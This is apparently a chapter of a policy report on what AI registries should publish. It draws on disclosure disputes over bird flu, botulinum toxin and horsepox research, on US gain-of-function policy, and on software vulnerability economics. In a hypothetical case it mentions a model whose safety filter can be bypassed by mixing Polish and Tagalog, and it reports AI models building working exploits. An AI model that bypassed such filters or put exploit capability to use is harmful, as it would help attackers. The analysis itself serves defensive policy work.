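The US government put more effort into identifying risky projects earlier. On 29 March, the day the board met, the government announced a policy requiring agencies to review proposed and ongoing federally funded work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, Akst reported in *Risky Research Review*. Agencies could now ask for changes to an experiment before it produced results that might need to be withheld.

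### A toxin without its sequence

A smaller case in October 2013 went more smoothly, at least at first. Scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported that bacteria from a baby with botulism made what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes the disease. Their tests suggested that existing antitoxins would not work well against it. After consulting several federal agencies, they published the discovery in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but withheld the toxin's gene sequence until somebody had developed a treatment.

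The scientists had set a condition for release, which the bird flu board never did. They had also told doctors the fact most useful to them, that an unusual toxin existed. But other laboratories could not easily check the claim that justified the secrecy, because they had neither the sequence nor, at first, the bacteria.

When federal laboratories obtained the strain, their findings contradicted the claim. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the strain's genome in December 2014. A 2015 study led by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that a standard antitoxin neutralised it, so no new treatment was needed.

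The original caution was still sensible given what the Californian team knew in 2013. Their mistake lasted more than a year partly because so few people could correct it. Immediately sending the strain and the sequence to two or three independent laboratories would have added little security risk and might have revealed the error within months.

### Rebuilding an extinct virus

Redacting the horsepox paper could not have answered the main objection to it. Scientists believe that horsepox, a relative of smallpox, has died out in nature, and do not consider it a serious danger to people. A team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta rebuilt the virus from DNA ordered from a company and published the work in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018. Tonix, an American drug company, supported the project in the hope of making a safer smallpox vaccine.

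Critics, including the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz, argued that the paper showed that someone could recreate smallpox in the same way. On this view, reporting the success was hazardous even with every method removed, which makes it a good example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Smallpox killed roughly three in ten of the people it infected before vaccination eradicated it, and only two laboratories officially hold the virus. Koblentz also thought the case for the new vaccine was weak, since safer alternatives to the old one already existed.

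Evans replied that the feasibility was already obvious. Other scientists had built the much smaller polio virus from scratch in 2002, and DNA synthesis had improved greatly since then. The journal's committee on research with potential for misuse judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The two sides disagreed mainly about who would learn something new from the announcement. A specialist in pox viruses probably learned little. A less expert group, or a government considering such a project, might have learned that it was worth funding. Nobody has a good way to measure how much the announcement encouraged such groups or governments.

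The argument about feasibility was largely over by the time *PLOS ONE* had to decide whether to publish. Evans had told a World Health Organization committee about the result in November 2016, Tonix had announced it in a press release in March 2017, and *Science* had reported it that July. The editors could still have withheld the methods, but it was already public knowledge that they worked.

### The order for a public list

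In all three cases, journals and officials dealt with single papers. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment. A Biden administration policy had been due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

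The White House's 2025 order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* suspended federal funding for dangerous biological research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. Section 6 required that policy to create "a publicly available source of information about research programs and awards". Institutions with federal funding would have to report their dangerous projects, including privately funded ones as far as the law allowed. The public would also see the projects the government had stopped, where legally possible. The only stated limits were national security and legitimate intellectual property.

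This would amount to a registry of hazardous work, and it answered an old complaint. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of these experiments, gave the Biden policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, has since found that the health department tells other federal bodies, but not the public, how many higher-risk pathogen projects it has reviewed and what their risks and safeguards are. Some department officials told the auditors they favoured releasing general information.

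Scientists first reacted more to the order's scope than to its list. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarised comments from experts who found the wording so vague and broad that it could stop useful, fairly safe studies. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

The government missed its September 2025 deadline for the policy. A former contractor who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late.

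### What the public can see by late 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Projects that might qualify go to a new independent review board, which is supposed to include specialists in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. The policy does not include the public list of projects described in section 6 of the order.

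| Information | Who receives it under the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Names of the review board's members | The public |
| The board's recommendations | The public, in a yearly report without sensitive material |
| Foreign organisations and people barred from taking part | The public, "as appropriate" |
| A project's risk assessment and safety plan | The funding agency and the board |
| Privately funded risky work at federally funded institutions | The main funding agency, then White House offices |
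| Projects stopped or suspended since 2025 | No provision for publication |

The yearly report is the closest thing to a registry. It must leave out anything that might compromise security, safety, business secrets or individuals' sensitive information, and the policy does not specify which fields it must contain. It could include a paragraph on each project or only the number of proposals the board approved and rejected. Private work gets even more protection, because agencies will treat the institutions' reports as proprietary business information where appropriate.

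ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health department's summary, says that a "public-facing" board will improve transparency and restore trust. Jay Bhattacharya, the head of the NIH, made a different argument for the board, that funding agencies would no longer evaluate their own work. This improves oversight, but someone who wants to know what is happening at a nearby university learns little from it.

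Even this system is not fully working. The policy required agencies to create the board within 90 days of its release on 28 July, by the count in Cobb (2026), *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. Agencies' detailed rules were due another 30 days later, although an earlier passage of the policy allows 180 days. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks changes for its researchers, still listed the NIH's rules as pending and the suspended research as paused.

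The most useful public records come from a separate reform of local biosafety committees, which review experiments at each institution. Since June 2025 the NIH has posted the committees' membership and has expected institutions to post meeting minutes online, which usually name the projects under review and the level of containment. Under a draft policy described by NIH (2026), the committees would oversee many more kinds of hazardous work, and institutions would keep the membership lists on their own websites. The public can currently get reports of laboratory accidents only through freedom of information requests.

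A resident can therefore learn a fair amount from one university's minutes. But getting a national picture requires collecting minutes from hundreds of websites, much as the American reading rooms make it slow to compare chemical plants. This may be a tolerable compromise, though it seems to have been unplanned.

### Who would end up on the list

Scientists complain mainly that it is unclear what the 2026 policy covers. Lipsitch warned that agencies could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy's purpose is to frighten people away from infectious disease research in general. Gronvall also points out that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce and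 run it to find out.

The projects already suspended support the worry about scope. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*, states that the NIH paused 40 projects in 2025 and that about half involved tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so experts rarely consider it a likely source of a sudden epidemic. Some other paused studies dealt with antibodies and used no live pathogen.

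The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should instead invest in safer facilities and training, and he welcomed pressure on other countries to meet American standards (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

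If the government published a list drawn up this way, neighbours might panic about a harmless antibody study, and the few entries that deserved attention would be hard to pick out. The second effect might be an advantage, since an attacker would have the same difficulty, but such an inaccurate list would not be much use for accountability.

A more accurate list would be more of a hazard, though perhaps a modest one. The NIH already publishes the titles and summaries of the projects it funds, so a list would reveal little new about any single project. But it would show which forty, out of many thousands, the government thinks are the ones to worry about. A ranking of AI models by biological skill would create the same attention hazard.

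The suspended projects would be the best ones to publish first. Publishing each one with the reason for its suspension would let a tuberculosis researcher show that the reason was wrong, and let everyone else judge whether the government was applying its definition sensibly. The order called for this information, but the policy oddly leaves it out.

### What carries over to AI registries

Naming a project is usually much safer than giving its method. In December 2011 the board was willing to let both flu teams announce their conclusions, and the Californian scientists described their toxin without publishing its sequence. The public part of a split entry for Kestrel 4 would follow the same pattern.

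Horsepox is the exception to watch for, because the news that something can be done may itself help attackers. If Kestrel 4 were the first model to give novices substantial help, attackers would learn from the announcement that such help was available. They would learn very little from the same announcement about the tenth such model. A registry might therefore wait a short, fixed period before publishing the line about a new kind of capability, so that officials can prepare, and publish later entries of the same kind at once.

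A vague public warning can exaggerate a risk. The flu virus and the toxin both sounded worse in summary than they turned out to be in detail. A line such as "serious biological risk found" could likewise make Kestrel 4 sound more dangerous than it is, and Northlight could not correct that impression without publishing the score. At least one independent group should therefore see the withheld evidence from the start and check whether it supports the public line and whether it needs to stay secret.

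Governments should also settle the rules before there is anything to withhold. By the time the flu board first met, Fouchier had addressed a conference and the papers had reached reviewers. The horsepox editors faced the question even later. The 2026 policy is meant to prompt earlier action. It requires researchers to consider "informational" risks before they apply for money, and its definition of serious harm explicitly includes information hazards. Northlight and its regulator could agree before the laboratory-planning test which results would be public, which would go to officials, and which would stay inside the company. This would also prevent the company from citing security as a reason to withhold results only after a bad score.

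The dispute over the flu papers shows most clearly that a restricted field needs readers who are legally allowed to open it. A law creating split entries would have to name those readers or say how people qualify, exempt the restricted part from public records requests, and state how foreign officials would get access. Foreign access matters because Kestrel 4 would have users in dozens of countries, and a health agency in Jakarta might need the details as much as one in Washington. To avoid repeating the problems of spring 2012, the registry's staff would need to look into export licences before an emergency.

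The 2026 policy includes a safeguard worth copying in AI registries. A researcher who decides that a project is not dangerous must say so in writing, and the review board may check up to 25% of those statements at random each year. AI registries also rely on self-assessment, since Dutch agencies classify their own algorithms and European companies exempt their own products. Randomly checking the systems left off a registry would find mistakes that its readers cannot see.

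### Where AI systems differ

Only a few laboratories could have tested what Fouchier left out, but anyone with an account can test Kestrel 4. A user who happens to mix Polish and Tagalog in one request might discover the gap in its filter without seeing a registry, and might post it online the same evening. Withholding a weakness in a deployed system therefore delays its discovery by an uncertain and often short time, whereas a withheld gene sequence can stay secret for years.

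However, users cannot discover everything. The laboratory-planning score comes from a test with the safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot repeat while the filter is working. Outsiders would find it even harder to examine a model that Northlight uses only inside the company. These facts can stay secret for about as long as dangerous findings in biology can.

Northlight also has remedies that no flu researcher had. It can repair the filter, restrict who may use the model or take it off the market. A precise description of the old gap then becomes mostly a historical record, unless the next version or other companies' filters share the weakness. Nothing could make the published flu mutations less informative after June 2012. A temporary restriction with a firm end date is therefore more attractive for AI than it was for bird flu, where the board had to make a single, irreversible choice.

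Hiding a gap in a model's filter works only while the provider controls the model. If Northlight had released Kestrel 4 for anyone to download, users could remove the filter, and the company could not repair or recall their copies. Hiding the gap would then protect almost nobody, and the laboratory-planning score would describe a capability that was already permanently available.

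## How much a registry entry helps an attacker

Hiding the gap in Kestrel 4's filter makes sense only if publishing it would help attackers more than what they could easily find out themselves. Computer security specialists have argued for decades about how much disclosure helps attackers, and their reasoning applies fairly well to registry entries.

### When secrecy works

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, tries to explain why armies hide their minefields while programmers often say that there is no security through obscurity. Swire argues that secrecy works best when attackers get few tries, learn little from each one and cannot share what they learn. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives can walk around it next time and tell others where it is. Secrecy works badly for mass-market software because hackers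 anywhere can probe it again and again with almost no effort.

By that reasoning, secrecy protects ClaimSort's €200 threshold better than it protects Kestrel 4's filter gap. A dishonest claimant can file only a few claims, never sees the scores and risks an investigation each time. Someone testing Kestrel 4's filter can try hundreds of requests in an evening, see immediately which ones work and post the results online.

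In his finished 2004 article, outlined in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire also asks how much disclosure helps defenders, for instance by teaching them how to repair a flaw. Combining the two questions gives four cases, each shown here with a field from the invented entries.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | "Public domain": Norvale's contact details | "Open source": ClaimSort's error rate |
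| Helps attackers a lot | "Military": the €200 threshold | "Information sharing": Kestrel 4's filter gap |

The filter gap belongs in the last box because other companies could check their own filters for it. That is a reason to tell those companies privately. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when many outsiders have to act and nobody can reach only the friendly ones. Northlight can repair its filter for every user at once, so its users do not need to know about the gap. Ostler Analytics would have to persuade each city to install a new version of ClaimSort, and with enough cities the news would leak anyway.

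Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that this was often hard to estimate.

### Weaknesses that are slow to repair

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against copying the disclosure habits of software security. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics argued that bad actors would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed a real one to study. Hackers make a similar argument for disclosing software flaws.

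Shevlane and Dafoe reply that software is unusually easy to defend. A company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to defend. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and hotels, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Many misuses of AI exploit things that are even harder to change, such as people's habit of trusting a voice they know, which criminals relied on when they faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone.

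Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make security worse in a significant share of AI cases. They deliberately leave out the benefits of openness other than security, such as accountability, so their argument is not enough to decide what a registry should publish. Their argument also fits some fields better than others. Northlight can patch a filter as quickly as it can patch a website. But if Kestrel 4 makes laboratory planning easier for novices, the lasting defences are vaccines, disease surveillance and controls on materials, which take years to put in place.

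They also say that a publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" between experts, who could have discovered the fact themselves, and complete beginners, who cannot use it. AI is now shifting that zone toward less skilled people. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the company's model to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. With such a model, a beginner can use a hint that would once have been useless to them, while a moderately skilled attacker no longer needs it.

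Researchers sometimes excuse a risky publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. The people who write a registry's rules have to ask this anyway, because the rules apply to every provider.

### A rough calculation

The extra harm that publishing a weakness causes each month is roughly:

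*number of capable attackers × chance that the fact is new to them × chance that it changes the outcome × size of the harm*

Publishing a weakness can also prevent harm, because some attackers already know about it and public pressure may get it fixed sooner. The figures below are illustrative, and those for pathogens are little more than placeholders.

| | €200 threshold (ClaimSort) | Filter gap (Kestrel 4) |
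|---|---|---|
| Capable attackers | 2,000 | 50 |
| Chance that the fact is new to them | 80% | 90% |
| Monthly chance that it changes the outcome | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harm each time | €150 | €10 billion |
| Extra harm per month if published | €24,000 | €4.5 million |
| Harm per month from those who already know | €6,000 | €0.5 million |
| Time to repair if kept secret | 12 months | 30 days |
| Longest repair time at which publishing breaks even | 2.4 months | 3 days |

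If Norvale keeps the threshold secret and takes a year to close the loophole, the people who already know about it cost the city €72,000. If the city publishes the threshold and closes the loophole in three months, everyone can exploit it during that time, and the city loses €90,000. Closing it in two months would reduce the loss to €60,000, which would make publication the better choice.

If a fifth of the attackers already know about a weakness, publication reduces the expected harm only if it cuts the repair time to less than a fifth of what it would otherwise be. The number of attackers and the size of the harm affect how much is at stake, but not whether publication is better. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on whether the chance of a filter gap leading to an epidemic is one in a thousand or one in a billion, which nobody knows. The share of attackers who already know is also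 hard to estimate, as Shostack warned, but Northlight could at least search its records for requests that got past the filter. That is better evidence than most software companies have.

The rule assumes that every attacker reads the registry on the first day, which exaggerates the danger of publishing. It also assumes that publicity leads to a repair. Norvale may have exempted small claims because investigating them costs more than it recovers, in which case publication would add €24,000 a month in losses without leading to a repair. Publishing Kestrel 4's laboratory-planning score wouldn't bring a quick repair either, because none exists, so the reason to publish it has to be accountability.

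A private order to repair can result in less expected harm than either secrecy or publication. If a regulator privately gave Northlight a week to close the gap, the expected harm would be about €117,000, compared with €500,000 for either a month of secrecy or publication followed by a three-day repair.

### Gaming a published rule

Computer scientists study evasion under the name "strategic classification". In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues model it as a game in which an institution announces a rule, and people then change their details whenever the benefit outweighs the effort or expense. If a school chose pupils by the number of books in their homes, for example, parents would soon buy books just to raise the count. The institution can anticipate this and design a rule that is hard to game.

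Legal scholars disagree about how often the danger is real. Bambauer and Zarsky, in *The Algorithm Game* (2018), describe gaming as a continuing contest of moves and countermoves, and point out that some of it is harmless or even desirable. Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), argue that officials invoke gaming too readily. Disclosure does harm mainly when people can easily change what the system measures without changing what it is meant to detect. Publishing that ClaimSort uses payroll records and past addresses would therefore do little to help a cheat, because a claimant cannot easily alter either, though the size of a claim is much easier to adjust.

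Colombia's government ranked households with a poverty score, and those below a cut-off qualified for welfare benefits. Camacho and Conover, in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), found that an implausible number of households began to score just under the cut-off at about the time the government released the formula to local officials. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were rewarding voters. The government had given the formula to officials rather than posting it publicly, so restricting a registry field to government readers does not rule out gaming, and the readers with the most to gain may be the ones who enter the data.

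American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. So many people split their deposits to stay below this public threshold that Congress made the practice a crime in 1986. Banks also report suspicious patterns in smaller amounts, so staying below $10,000 doesn't guarantee that a deposit will go unreported. Norvale could create similar uncertainty by investigating a few small claims at random. Publishing the €200 threshold would then do much less damage, because nobody could rely on a smaller claim escaping investigation.

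Policing is closer to Swire's military case. Unlike a pit, which a trespasser discovers by falling in, a hidden camera can go unnoticed, so secret surveillance can keep working through repeated attacks. Swire judged that better security alone probably could not justify publishing the code of Carnivore, an email surveillance system, though other reasons such as accountability might.

### What happens when software flaws become public

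Studies of software flaws support both sides. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that used a flaw before its public disclosure. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000, so most attackers evidently had not known about the flaws until then.

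Disclosure also speeds up repairs. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. By the break-even rule, a speedup of that size would reduce harm only if around 40% of the attackers already knew about the flaw. This supports researchers' usual practice of warning the company before disclosing a flaw publicly.

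Attackers have since become faster. Rapid7, a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. Rapid7 partly credits AI and automation, but the figures alone don't establish that, and some of the drop may be because officials now update the list sooner. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that defenders became slower to detect intruders, whose median time inside a network before detection rose from 11 days to 14.

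By April 2026, Carlini and colleagues had tested Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, on flaws that had already been patched. For each attack, they gave it only the flaw's public reference number and a pointer to the patch, and it produced working attacks without further help. Each one had typically taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. Attackers have always been able to use a patch to locate a flaw, but they can now exploit the flaw before many users have installed the patch.

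A registry should therefore count a weakness as repaired only when the repair has reached every copy in use. Kestrel 4 runs on Northlight's own servers, so a repair may reach every copy within minutes. With ClaimSort, it could take months for the last city to install the new version.

Fixed publication deadlines have become riskier for the same reason. In April, Anthropic promised to reveal the flaws described in its post within 135 days of reporting them. Such a deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry, but in November most of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, a strict deadline could expose many unpatched flaws.

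### Publishing a capability and restricting the model

Anthropic was open about what Mythos Preview could do. It announced that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one test on Firefox code without some of the browser's usual protections, Mythos Preview built a working attack 181 times, while its predecessor had done so twice in several hundred attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling. Outside evaluators published their own results, reposted by OODA Loop, which describe multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks.

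Anthropic withheld the model and the details of unpatched flaws. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's main worry was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, more than its skill at finding them. OpenAI took a similar approach in September, when it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get the strongest of those abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

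For models like these, a registry row on hacking ability would add almost nothing to what the companies have already announced. They had a commercial motive to announce it, since a frightening test result also advertises a powerful product, and both were preparing to sell shares. But their behaviour suggests that they consider access to a model more dangerous than knowledge of its scores.

The April announcement may still have been an idea hazard, because it showed rival laboratories and hostile governments that such a model was feasible. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, so silence would probably not have delayed them much. The warning also gave the maintainers of ordinary software a reason to prepare.

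### An announcement without the algorithms

In July 2026 Anthropic also openly published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Findings about cryptography already in use got very different treatment. On 2 December three US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

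Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a few more details in a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

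Vagueness caused problems, as it had in the bird flu dispute. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with rumours, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The vagueness also left companies unable to tell which of their systems to replace first.

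Secrecy was probably still the right choice. A mathematical weakness can take years to remove, because every organisation that uses the method has to replace it. The two companies had planned to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Publication could not have shortened the work enough to pass the break-even test unless attackers already knew a great deal. Defenders also do not need the details, since they can move to the new standards whichever older algorithm is weak. Swire noted in 2001 that secrecy would matter more again if mathematicians ever weakened the main encryption method of the day.

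The announcement still helped attackers. The internet relies on a small number of cryptographic methods, so a well-funded team that learns some of them have a weakness an AI model can find knows where to look. Both companies argue that other countries' laboratories would reach the same result anyway. The public has to take their word, and the government's, that the threat is not immediate. Unlike Anthropic's April post on software flaws, the statement included no hashes, so it gives outsiders no way to check later what the companies knew in December.

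### Grading the fields

The grades below are judgements about publishing one field of one entry. They run roughly from the safest field to the most dangerous.

| Field | Hazard | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name, purpose, operator, legal basis | Negligible | Letters and contracts often show these already |
| Human review and how to appeal | Negligible | Helps people contest a decision, not avoid detection |
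| Error rates | Low | Show how often a system fails, not how to make it fail |
| Types of data used | Low | People can rarely change their records cheaply |
| Supplier and underlying model | Low | Procurement records often show them, but bulk matters |
| Size and computing power | Low | Of more use to rivals than to attackers |
| Weakness repaired in every copy | Low | Matters only if other systems share it |
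| Current software version | Moderate | Lets an attacker match the system to published flaws |
| Dangerous-capability score | Low to high | Depends on whether comparable models are already public |
| Exact decision threshold | Moderate to high | Cheap to exploit unless random checks back it up |
| Detailed test questions and methods | High | May contain the dangerous knowledge itself |
| Protection of the model against theft | High | Tells a thief what to defeat |
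| Unrepaired weakness | High | Useful at once to anyone who can reach the system |

These grades distinguish between fields that McKernon and colleagues would keep confidential, such as a model's size and the ways around its safeguards. The main exception to the top row is a covert police tool, because even its existence may be worth hiding.

### Harmless entries in bulk

In 2017 the fitness company Strava published a world map of its users' combined exercise routes. A student later noticed that the map outlined military bases in places where few other people went running, although no single soldier's route had revealed much.

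A registry could also reveal which suppliers many cities share. One entry naming Ostler Analytics is harmless, but a hacker could learn from two hundred such entries that breaking into one small company might give access to two hundred cities. Hackers used this route in 2020, when they hid malicious code in an update to network software from SolarWinds and about 18,000 customers installed it. SolarWinds had advertised its best-known customers on its website and removed the list after the attack. The hackers may never have needed the list, and supplier information like this is typically public anyway, because companies advertise their clients and governments publish contracts.

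The same list would also let a regulator warn all two hundred cities within an hour, or let a council notice that the whole country depends on one firm. Hiding suppliers would lose those benefits for a modest gain in security. Listing the current version alongside the supplier and deployer is more dangerous, because it shows which cities have not yet installed a fix. Withholding the current version is enough to prevent this.

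Scattering the information over many websites protects it less than it used to. Swire considered in 2004 how search engines enlarge the public domain, and an AI agent can now collect entries from hundreds of municipal sites overnight. Download limits will not stop a patient reader, so officials should assume, when deciding what to publish, that somebody will combine all of it.

Publishing a ranking is harder to justify than publishing a list of suppliers, because a ranking saves an attacker the work of comparing the entries. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had to consider this problem in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), which assesses how far such tools could assist misuse. Totals for each type of tool would show governments where safeguards are missing without pointing attackers to a particular tool. Results that name individual tools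 would be better shared through the clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues propose, since defenders would hear of them first. One of their hypothetical scenarios involves this kind of tool, an openly available biological design program that somebody has improved.

There is no well-known case of an attack that began with an AI registry. This is only mildly reassuring, because today's registries contain few of the fields in the lower half of the table, and investigators seldom find out what an attacker read. Someone who learns of the €200 threshold and stays below it will never face an investigation. But Norvale could look for the effect by comparing the number of claims just under €200 in its own records before and after publication, much as Camacho and Conover did with Colombia's poverty scores.
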